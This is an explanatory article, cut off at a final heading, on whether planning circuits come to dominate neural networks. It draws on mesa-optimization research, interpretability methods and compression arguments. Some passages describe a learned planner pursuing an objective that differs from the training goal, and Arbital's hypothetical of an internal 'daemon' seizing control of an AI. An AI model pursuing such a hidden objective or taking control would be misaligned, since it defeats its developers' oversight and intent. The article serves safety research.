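# Whether planning circuits come to dominate the neural networks that learn them

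## Planners and heuristics inside a trained network

In machine learning, a planner is a component of a neural network that represents possible future actions or outcomes and selects among them by how well they serve a goal. Programmers sometimes build one in, but training a network to win a game or continue a text can also produce a planner that nobody designed, alongside many simpler learned rules. The planner and the rules then share the same network and computing steps. It is an open question whether such a planner eventually takes over most of the network or stays one component among many. The question matters to AI safety researchers because a network whose output came mostly from a planner might keep pursuing that planner's goal in situations its training never covered.

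### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights or parameters. An input such as a chess position enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W, adds an offset b, and applies a nonlinear function σ, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero:

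h = σ(Wx + b)

The numbers in h are activations. They last only while the network handles one input, while the weights stay the same across inputs. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to the output. In a feed-forward network, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can run the same layers repeatedly. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running a new forward pass for each token with its own earlier text as part of the input.

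Training sets the weights. The engineers choose a loss L, a number that is high when the network performs badly, and an algorithm called gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight alone increases. Rules, plans and components form because some combinations of weights lower the loss, although the formula has no terms for them.

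They also form piece by piece. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that gradient descent changes each parameter in the direction that helps given the current values of all the others. A new piece of computation therefore improves performance only when the pieces it depends on already work, so pieces with few dependencies probably develop first. An optimization algorithm has many dependencies, and a large part of it may have to be in place before performance improves at all.

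In interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute, a circuit is a part of the weights and activations that together carry out one identifiable computation. A chess network might have one circuit that detects attacked pieces and another that compares material, both using the same encoding of the board from the early layers. Circuits can also share the activations that hold their results. A circuit often stores its result as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many of them, so a single activation can carry part of several results. A layer with 500 activations has room for 500 mutually perpendicular directions. It can hold more if the directions overlap a little, but the circuits then interfere with each other. The limited stock of parameters and activation dimensions is the network's capacity, which a planner must share with everything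 else the network computes.

### Heuristics, search and mesa-optimizers

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a situation to a response without comparing alternatives. "If the opponent has two in a row, block the third square" is a heuristic for tic-tac-toe. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules can play that game perfectly. By contrast, the strongest chess programs they could point to in 2019 combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search, which tries a move, the replies to it and the answers to those, then picks the first move with the best prospects. Search here means generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing the best.

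Engineers can also train a network to give directly the answer that a search would have computed. This is called amortisation, because the heavy computation is done during training and each later answer requires only a forward pass. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare make the same distinction. They give "amortized inference" as another name for learning a model from data, and they list search among the uses of a trained model, for example generating N answers and keeping the best. A well-amortised network can play the moves a search would choose without searching, so good moves alone do not show that a network plans.

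Hubinger and colleagues accordingly define an optimizer by its insides. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function, and if the system represents that function explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs an optimization process, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". On the simplifying assumption that the network optimizes perfectly, they write the relation between the two as a maximization inside a maximization:

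θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The policy π is a rule for acting. A network with weights θ picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa (right), and training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective, O_base (left). Training therefore affects O_mesa only through the behaviour that O_mesa produces, and the two objectives can differ in ways the training data do not reveal.

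The paper also cautions that "mesa-optimizer" refers to a whole network that implements some optimization process, not to a subsystem or "subagent" inside it. A planner is a component, and a network that contains one may still act mostly on its heuristics. Classifying such a network as a mesa-optimizer or not leaves out how much the planner influences its behavior.

### Plans without search, and steering without plans

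A network may represent a plan, search over plans, or steer towards a result by correcting its errors. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these.

Representation is the easiest to detect. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity out of the activations, and finds that it can predict a word the model will write several tokens later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) shows why this isn't enough to establish planning. A probe could also predict many future tokens if the model always wrote the same token or counted 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither task requires planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations merely compatible with planning, which a probe can find, from sites that causally shape the later text, which a researcher can establish only by altering the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

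The causal definitions are fairly exact. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) works with latents, which are single features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. It counts a model as planning for a future token if some latent at an earlier position meets two conditions. The token must be among the top K candidates when the latent's direction is translated into the model's vocabulary, and subtracting that direction from the activations and regenerating the text must affect the token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter definition. The representation must cause both the planned word to appear and the model to write a context that makes room for it. If a model represents "Austin" just before it writes "is", this counts as backward planning only if the "Austin" representation helps to cause the "is".

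None of these definitions requires the model to consider more than one candidate. A model that produced a rhyme word from a learned association, without comparing it with others, and then wrote towards it would satisfy them. Evidence of this kind shows that a plan exists and has effects, both of which are necessary for a planner, but leaves open whether the model selected the plan from among alternatives.

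Steering by feedback raises the opposite difficulty, since it can look purposeful without any plan. Abram Demski took this up in *Selection vs Control*, soon after the mesa-optimization work appeared. He describes a selection process as one that can try any option in a space of possibilities, gets a score for each, and then outputs a single choice. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result, is a typical case. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but each adjustment changes what it can do next, and it gets no feedback on the paths it didn't take.

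Selection and control can nest. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, because it cannot take a move back, but it picks each move by selection inside a model of the board. Demski also describes an intermediate case, a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple world model but computes its course by formula, though he is not sure real missiles work this way. The 2019 definition excludes such a missile because it does no search, even though it has a model and an objective.

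A co-author of the mesa-optimization paper explained in a comment on Demski's essay why the paper considered only selection. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had "fairly low confidence" in this, and added that behaviour causes the damage in any case. Demski replied that missile-like controllers use little processing power, so a technique that removed internal search by penalizing computation might not remove them. A network can therefore steer competently towards a goal while hardly any of it plans.

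Unlike a thermostat, a planner has a model in which it can try things out. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* uses a pile of rocks to illustrate the drawbacks of searching a model. One can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as a drifting scale or a mistake in matching the winning row to its rock. A planner in a network also searches a model, so it needs weights and activations to model consequences as well as to compare them. Heuristics may use the same model, which can make it hard to tell which parts of the network belong to the planner.

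### How much a search has to enumerate

The word "search" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and some disputes about whether trained networks will search arise because people mean different things by it. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* by johnswentworth (2022), the pen name of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes both. For the narrow sense, Wentworth quotes Ivan Vendrov's phrase "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". He himself uses a broader sense, in which a general-purpose search takes any goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that scores well on it, by whatever method.

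johnswentworth gives the example of a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Free time is harder to find than a shop, so the person first looks for a gap in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, then remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so the person doesn't list possible trips and grade them. He thinks that people who equate search with enumeration are right that enumeration is inefficient, but wrong to conclude that training will not produce search of any kind.

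Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this lets in too much. For example, one can fit a straight line to data by inverting a matrix, which gives the best line without comparing it with any others. Sourbut counts this as a powerful heuristic and reserves "search" for procedures that weigh proposals, though he allows that a skilled reasoner may need only one. Leon Lang, by contrast, suggested that the computer that finds the open shops must surely go through a database. johnswentworth replied that enumeration is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small.

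Sourbut's criterion, selection among represented possibilities, seems the better one for finding planners in networks. It excludes the matrix inversion but includes the shopper, who rules out whole afternoons without ever forming a complete plan. But the choice of criterion affects how large a planner one should expect to find. A planner that enumerates candidates has to evaluate many of them for every decision, which takes either many sequential steps or many parallel copies of the same machinery. A planner that works through constraints might be much smaller and harder to detect.

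### A bottle cap, a thermostat, a route-finder and a grandmaster

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that an object can reliably produce an effect without aiming at it. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't represent or compare anything. The designer did the searching by trying out possible caps.

An ordinary thermostat is a harder case because it does represent a goal, its target temperature. It compares the room's temperature with the target and switches the heating on or off. But an explicit goal is not enough to make a system a planner. The thermostat never represents what the room would be like with the heating on and with it off, so it has no alternatives to choose between.

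A\* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding routes. Suppose it has to get from Los Angeles to Seattle. It keeps a list of places it has reached, and for each place n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the road distance so far and h(n) is the straight-line distance still to go. It takes the place with the lowest total, adds that place's neighbours to the list, and repeats until Seattle itself comes up with the lowest total. Because the straight line never overestimates the road, the route it returns is the shortest. A\* is a planner on either reading of search, although, as johnswentworth stresses, it compares partial routes and never draws up a list of complete ones. It also works unchanged for any other pair of cities. Computer scientists call h a heuristic too, but h is an estimate that guides a search, whereas the heuristics that compete with a planner answer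 without one.

The last case is a chess grandmaster with one second to move. That is too short to work through a tree of variations, so the move comes from pattern recognition. Years of play, much of it involving slow calculation, trained that recognition, so the fast move approximates what a search would have found. This is amortisation, and in that second the grandmaster is using heuristics. With half an hour on the clock, the same person plans. In his comment on johnswentworth's essay, Lang recalls an interview in which Magnus Carlsen described searching some positions fairly exhaustively and finding it effortful. But if two moves come to mind within the second and the player briefly considers the likely reply to each, the player is comparing represented futures. That is planning, though on a very small scale and heavily dependent on trained recognition. Classifying the grandmaster as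 "planner" or "not a planner" would therefore leave out most of how the move was chosen.

### From daemons to shares

The worry that one optimizer might give rise to another is more than twenty years old. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a thread that Wei Dai started on the SL4 mailing list on the last day of 2003. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which the wiki dates to "probably" 2016, states the worry more fully. It defines a daemon as an optimizer that emerges from a system under heavy optimization pressure. Its main example is natural selection, which optimized DNA for reproduction and in one case produced brains that pursue their own goals.

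Arbital also describes a scenario in which an advanced AI optimizes one of its internal systems so hard that a daemon emerges and takes control of the AI to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. For the AI case, the article gives the outcome but no mechanism. It suggests that a three-layer, non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons will probably never produce a daemon, however hard one optimizes it. Jessica Taylor followed with two posts in February 2017 and argued in one of them that maximally efficient agents would probably have an "anti-daemon immune system".

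In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace this framework. They thought "daemon" carried anthropomorphic connotations from the discussion of humans and evolution, and they insisted that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself rather than an intruder that seizes it. They asked instead under what circumstances a trained model will be an optimizer and, when it is one, what its objective will be. At the time, they expected that producing an example would take an artificial set-up. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, as an existing mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent.

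Neither question is about how large a role planning has in a network. Imagine two networks that play chess equally well. In one, heuristics supply two good moves, and a small circuit near the output looks one reply ahead to choose between them. In the other, most of the layers search a tree of moves and replies, and the heuristics do little beyond encoding the board. Both networks search for moves that score well on an explicit objective, so both are mesa-optimizers by the 2019 definition. They differ in how much of the network the planner uses, and perhaps in how much of the play depends on it. The definition does not settle whether further training would turn the first network into the second.

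## What it would mean for a planner to dominate

A planner could dominate a chess network in three senses. It could fill more of the network, and many people would call it dominant if further training enlarged it from a small circuit until it filled most of the layers. More of the play could also depend on it, but a planner can fill much of the network while little of the play depends on it, or the reverse. Finally, it could outcompete the network's other circuits and leave them with almost nothing, which is a claim about where training leads rather than about the network at any one moment.

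### What the circuits share

All circuits draw on the same parameters. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates how many small circuits can share one large network. Superposition is the storage of features in overlapping directions, and a neuron is one unit of a layer, with its own activation. The post builds a network D neurons wide out of T circuits, each d neurons wide, and assumes that at most z of them are active on any one pass. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest number that fits without serious errors is

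T_max ≈ D² / (z²d²)

D² is the number of weights between two layers of the network, and d² is the number between two layers of a circuit. So the formula gives roughly the number of circuits whose parameters would fit side by side, divided by z². A network 1,000 neurons wide could hold about 10,000 circuits of width 10 if only one ran at a time, but only about 100 if ten ran together. The limit comes from noise, because an inactive circuit has activations of zero but its weights remain, and stray signals leak through them and back into the active circuits. A planner that ran on every input would therefore leave less room for heuristics than you would expect from its parameter count.

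Computing with features takes much more of a network's capacity than storing them. By the post's estimate, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits grows only with the square of the width. The post analyses only one construction, and a trained network might do better. But Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves that, for a broad class of problems, any network that computes m features in superposition needs at least on the order of m log m parameters.

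Circuits also share activation dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks of neurons, which process each token separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes each head and neuron as reading and writing its own directions in the stream, so an earlier part can influence a later one when the directions it writes line up with those the later one reads. Part of the stream may go unused. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with a stream 768 numbers wide and found that it used about a quarter of that width, the same quarter at every depth. This result comes from one small model, but it fits the estimate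 that storage is the less scarce resource.

Serial depth matters more to a planner than to a heuristic, because a planner has to predict outcomes before it can compare them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps such as written reasoning, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) finds that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. A language model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, but within a single pass the limit is strict. A planner and a heuristic can both use layer 5, for example, so they compete for width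 within the layer rather than for depth.

Attention is also limited. A standard head's weights over the tokens it can see sum to one, so a head that retrieves a planned word has less weight left for anything else. The circuits also share a single loss, so once the heuristics get an example right, there is little error left on it for a planner to reduce. This affects how training allocates capacity. In a fixed architecture, then, the scarcest resources are parameters and, for a planner, layers for sequential steps.

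Running time is not scarce in the same way. An ordinary dense network multiplies its activations by every weight on every pass, whether or not the result affects the output. A planner that forms in existing weights therefore adds no running time, and setting its weights to zero would save none. (Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because they send each token through only some of their blocks.) Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what the layer received, whatever word the model is about to produce. The architecture fixes the number of multiplications, so circuits compete over what those multiplications compute.

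### Resource share, control share and winner-take-all

A planner's resource share is the fraction of some resource that it uses. For parameters,

R = N_planner / N_total

and one can write the same ratio for activation dimensions or computing steps. Its control share is the fraction of the network's performance that depends on it:

C = (J − J_ablated) / J

Here J is the intact network's average reward, measured from the level that random moves would reach, and J_ablated is the reward after removing or neutralising the planner. Resource shares add up to 100% if each parameter belongs to one component, but control shares may not. If a move requires both a planner and an attack detector, removing either ruins the move, so each has a control share of 100%. If either is enough on its own, removing only one has no effect, so each has a control share of zero.

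A tiny component can have a large control share. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave statements to four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how strongly each favoured the correct verdict, "true" or "false". They then set selected neurons to the values those neurons take on a matching statement with the opposite answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron accounted for 52.7% of the effect. In each of the other three models, a pair accounted for 53.9% to 56.6%. These neurons, which don't plan, probably carry the result of work that many earlier parts of the network did. A small plan comparison near the output could have a large control share for the same reason.

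A planner could also fill most of a network yet control little of its behavior. Suppose the planner works out a good move in every position, but the network's heuristics would nearly always produce the same move without it. Ablating the planner would then barely weaken the network's play, except in the few positions where the heuristics fail.

Winner-take-all describes how circuits compete during training, so measuring a planner's share of the parameters once cannot establish it. A planner with 60% of the parameters might be at a stable balance, and would return to that share if someone shrank it a little and resumed training, while a planner with 10% might be growing toward nearly all of them. Heuristics could also win and leave the planner with few parameters. Even a planner with nearly all the parameters could determine only a small fraction of the outputs, if a small rule handled nine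 inputs in ten and the network used the planner only for the rest.

### An invented network of 100 million parameters

A hypothetical game-playing network has 100 million parameters. Of these, 5 million compare plans, 60 million model the world by predicting what each action would lead to, and 35 million hold heuristics. Ablating the parameters that compare plans removes 70% of the reward.

| Measure | Planner = plan comparison | Planner = plan comparison and world model |
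|---|---|---|
| Resource share (parameters) | 5% | 65% |
| Control share | 70% | Not known without another ablation |
| Winner-take-all | No sign of it: heuristics hold seven times as much | No sign of it: heuristics still hold 35% |

If the planner is only the part that compares plans, it accounts for most of the reward but few of the parameters. If it also includes the world model, it has most of the parameters too, even though the network is the same. The 70% figure applies only to the narrower definition, because the experiment left the world model in place. Suppose that ablating both parts removes 95% of the reward. That figure could overstate the role of planning, because some of the extra 25 points may come from heuristics that also rely on the world model.

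Whether a planner dominates also depends on which resource is measured. If the network ran the plan comparison 20 times for each move and everything else once, the comparison's 5 million parameters would be used in 100 million multiplications, and the other 95 million parameters in 95 million. The comparison would then account for 5% of the parameters and about 51% of the multiplications.

### Where the planner ends and the world model begins

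The planner cannot work without the world model, but heuristics may use it too, and the network might have learned it without ever planning. One compromise is to count as part of the planner only the world-model parameters that the heuristics do not use. If the heuristics use 40 million of the 60 million, the planner has the other 20 million plus its own 5 million, or 25% of the network. Counting none of the world model would give the planner 5%, and counting all of it would give 65%, so a claim that planners dominate networks means little unless it specifies what counts as part of the planner.

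The 25% seems the most useful figure for judging whether a planner crowds out heuristics, because a world model they share takes nothing away from the heuristics. But computing it requires knowing which parameters the heuristics share, which is hard to determine in real networks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, from five language models. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. In the model they studied most closely, the parts that all the tasks shared were mostly feed-forward blocks.

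Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. None of the six tasks is a planning task, but a search for a planner among whole blocks would probably pick up much of what the network uses for everything else, and a search among neurons might find a different planner for every input.

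### Probes and activation patching

A probe computes a guess ŷ = g(Wh + b) from the activations h at some layer. It can find information a planner would need, such as the square where a piece will stand in three moves. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, that information may be left over from earlier processing, and the later layers may never use it.

A probe can decode information that the network does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer picked the right answer on 73.9% of trials where the model itself had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer, while in the middle layers, changing certain activations flipped the answer even though probes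 found little in them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe used with those the model's output was sensitive to. Ablating features in both groups changed the output much more than ablating an equal number that only the probe used. So a probe measures neither a planner's resource share nor its control share, though it can suggest where to intervene.

Activation patching is one such intervention. A researcher runs the network on a normal input and an altered one, say two positions that call for different plans, and copies some activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction matters. Copying activations from the normal run into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. If a planner and a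 heuristic would each produce the right move alone, restoring the planner's normal activations brings the move back, but replacing them with altered ones changes nothing. The first test then suggests that the planner fully controls the move, while the second suggests that it has no control over it.

The choice of score can distort the result too. Probabilities exaggerate an effect near a threshold, while accuracy doesn't change if the effect stops short of one. The same paper therefore recommends logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already found that conclusions about the same model could depend on the score used and on how the input was altered.

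### Ablation, backups and overlapping directions

Ablation is the most direct way to estimate a control share. Researchers may set a component's activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on some other input. Removing any part of a network tends to do some harm, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of parts of the same number and type. The 70% in the invented network would need a similar comparison, with the effect of removing another 5 million parameters chosen at random.

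Backup circuits are a more serious difficulty. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. The total effect ought to be at least as large, because ablation can also break the parts that depend on the layer, but it was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than it had before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation across model sizes and families.

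If heuristics compensate for a missing planner, ablation correctly gives what the network would lose without the planner but understates what the planner was doing while it was there. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that makes this easier to handle. They think nothing switches on after an ablation, and that some later components push against the ablated one all the time, so that removing it releases the push. They varied the strength λ of the original signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and fitted the contribution of each later component r to a straight line:

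E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components tested, and it was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that they pushed against the signal. The fitted lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well. Setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average generally correspond to different values of λ, so they can give different control shares for the same component. A curve over several strengths would be more informative than one number. But the evidence is narrow, because it comes from true-or-false verdicts and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, an older model.

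Overlapping directions make the estimate of the planner's control share too high. Suppose a planner's result lies along one direction in the activations, a heuristic's lies along another, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Deleting the planner's direction also removes 0.3², or 9%, of the heuristic's signal. If the planner uses five mutually perpendicular directions, each with the same overlap, deleting them all removes 45%. The network would then play worse partly because the heuristic was damaged. Backups bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

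### Counting the parts and splitting the parameters

Estimating a circuit's share of resources requires counting what it uses, and even for a single predicted word, several defensible counting rules give very different answers. The usual method adds up the absolute size of every component's contribution to the word's logit. Oskin found that, by this method, a single prediction rests on between 3,000 and 200,000 components, depending on the model. But many contributions cancel, and when he divided by the net total instead, the count fell to dozens. In his own 12-layer model, 53 components carried 90% of a typical prediction, 13 were necessary for it, and 8 were enough to produce it with every other component at that position set to zero.

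Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which writes a network's whole list of parameters as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

APD adjusts the components so that they add up to the original network, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. A component can spread over many neurons and layers, as a planner might. But each one has as many parameters as the entire network, so the method takes a lot of computation, and it relies on gradients to estimate which components matter. Braun and colleagues tested it only on toy models whose correct decomposition they already knew.

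*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposes a replacement for APD, called SPD, that splits each table of weights into much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second, small network learns to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same, while a penalty keeps g low. Pieces with g = 0 must therefore be removable wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. SPD succeeded on toy models where APD had failed, but the paper left open how to group the pieces into larger mechanisms.

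In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and called the result adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needed 205, or 2.1%. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so counting heads would misjudge the size of a circuit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a related method that recovered connections between attention heads in a known circuit but did not completely separate every mechanism.

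These are the closest existing tools for measuring a planner's resource share, but the 2.1% is a rough figure. VPD left out the tables that translate between words and activations, which hold more than half of the model's parameters. With random ablations, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training, and a longer search for damaging ablations found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose ablation drastically changed the output. Backup circuits are also a problem. If a planner and a heuristic would produce the same move, the definition requires only one of them to count as important, and the penalty favours whichever needs fewer pieces. That would usually be the heuristic, so the planner could be missing from the count on inputs where the two agree.

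## Whether a general planner is the cheaper solution

One planner might replace hundreds of heuristics and still take less to specify than they did. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a planner to spread through a network once training has produced one. Hubinger and colleagues used an early form of the argument to explain why training might produce an optimizer at all, and later writers applied it to how much an optimizer would take over. Its premises and conclusion are:

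1. Good behaviour in a varied environment requires a complicated policy.
2. Among solutions that perform equally well, training favours the simpler ones.
3. A planner is a compressed form of a complicated policy.
4. Training therefore replaces heuristics with the planner wherever the planner does as well as they do.

Suppose a network must output a path through one long maze with 5,000 junctions, each offering two ways on. A list of the correct turns takes 5,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze might take only 2,000, because it works out the turns from the maze it receives. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if training selects for short programs, it might produce the general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. They contrast this with a classifier trained on random noise. Random noise has no pattern to exploit, so no program could be much shorter than the list of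 answers.

The measure in this example is description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down, however long it takes to run. Much of the later disagreement is about whether training favors programs with shorter descriptions.

### The handover condition

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a forum post, turns the argument into a condition for when a planner takes over. It starts from a network that has memorised a complicated optimal policy and is still training under mild pressure towards simplicity. A planner forms that agrees with the memorised policy in only a few straightforward situations. If S is a set of such situations and C stands for complexity, the planner takes over S when

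C(policy on S) > C(planner) + C(S)

where C(S) is the cost of specifying which situations belong to S. The network behaves as before but has become simpler.

Take some invented numbers. Heuristics cost 1,000 bits for each kind of situation. A planner costs 20,000 bits once, and the routing that recognises a kind of situation and passes it to the planner costs 100 bits per kind. For k kinds, the planner is cheaper when

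1,000k > 20,000 + 100k

The planner and its routing take fewer bits than the heuristics once there are at least 23 kinds. With 22 kinds, the heuristics take 22,000 bits and the planner with its routing takes 22,200. With 23 kinds, the heuristics take 23,000 bits and the planner with its routing takes 22,300. With 1,000 kinds, the planner with its routing replaces a million bits of heuristics with 120,000 bits.

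Once the planner exists, the bits needed to build it have already been spent. Each further kind that it handles well adds only 100 bits of routing and saves 900. Replacing even a 150-bit heuristic now saves bits, although a planner built only to replace heuristics that small would need 401 kinds to produce a net saving. Only heuristics of less than 100 bits are smaller than the routing that would replace them. The words "once it arises" matter because a planner is worth building only if it has many uses, but an existing one is worth extending for even a small saving. If the argument is right, a planner that gets started should therefore go on to handle nearly everything it is good at.

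Even then, the planner might not fill the network. In the case with 1,000 kinds, it accounts for 20,000 of the 120,000 bits, or one sixth, and routing accounts for the rest. The planner's control share could still be close to 100%. The argument is mainly about control, and it leaves open how the network would use the 880,000 bits that the heuristics no longer occupy.

The post adds that a planner might outperform the heuristics, in which case training would favour it even without any preference for simplicity. It supports this with an analogy to human evolution. Hominids went from small tribes to a global civilisation very quickly once they could accumulate cultural knowledge, so perhaps the first planner in a network would also make far better use of the resources it shares with the heuristics. But this is a single case, and the post attributes the human advance more to culture than to a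 change in the brain.

### What a planner has to know

The example assumes that the planner needs no extra knowledge for each kind of situation. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, thought that assumption plainly false, because training builds knowledge of the domain into heuristics and an optimizer without that knowledge would have to work it out again. The commenter gave an example from computer science. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true is hard in general, but easy if every clause of the formula has at most two terms. A solver that exploits this structure beats a general one, but someone has to build in the knowledge of that structure. A co-author of the paper replied that the resources an optimizer needs have to be only roughly independent of the environment.

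According to another comment on the same page, a search requires the available options, their consequences, and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, did not have to learn the consequences because its programmers gave it the rules, which it used to simulate moves. The systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. A planner inside a network usually has to rely on a learned world model, which adds to the resources it needs unless the heuristics already use the same model.

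Heuristics share parts too, and this reduces the benefit of removing them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 bits in each heuristic describe features that other circuits also use. Deleting the heuristic frees only 400 bits. The point at which the planner pays is sensitive to such details:

| Change to the example | Saving per kind | Planner pays from |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 bits | 23 kinds |
| Planner needs 300 bits of knowledge about each kind | 600 bits | 34 kinds |
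| Other circuits use 600 bits of each heuristic | 300 bits | 67 kinds |
| Planner needs 850 bits of knowledge about each kind | 50 bits | 401 kinds |

If the planner needed 900 bits or more about each kind, it would never save space. So a planner is a compressed policy only to the extent that the same knowledge applies to many situations.

### Whether heuristics could be enough

Hubinger and colleagues expected heuristics to do well in many systems. Training a network takes much more computation than running it once, so it often makes sense to do the optimizing during training and leave a network of highly tuned heuristics. They thought this approach no longer worked best for board games such as chess and Go, since the best programs searched explicitly.

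A commenter on the forum version disagreed, arguing that AlphaZero would surely remain very good without its tree search and that a very large bundle of heuristics could play chess arbitrarily well with enough capacity and training. One of the paper's authors believed that AlphaZero without the search played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that its network was already doing some search internally. The commenter predicted that if the network was doing something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would stop doing so.

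That prediction follows from the compression argument, though it conflicts with a common intuition that larger networks should plan more. Hubinger and colleagues say that limited size pushes training towards compressed policies, because a small network must get as much performance as it can from each parameter. In a larger network that pressure is weaker, and there is room for heuristics that a smaller network could not fit. But there is also room for a better planner and world model, and the argument doesn't determine which effect is greater.

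Heuristics seem hopeless for some tasks. A third participant proposed a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, which a cryptographic hash function then scrambles into a new one. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. The scrambling leaves no pattern that anyone knows how to exploit, so choosing well requires computing what follows from each choice, and there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible games. The defender of heuristics agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them. Most practical tasks lie somewhere between this game and chess, where patterns help a great deal.

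### Which kind of simplicity training favours

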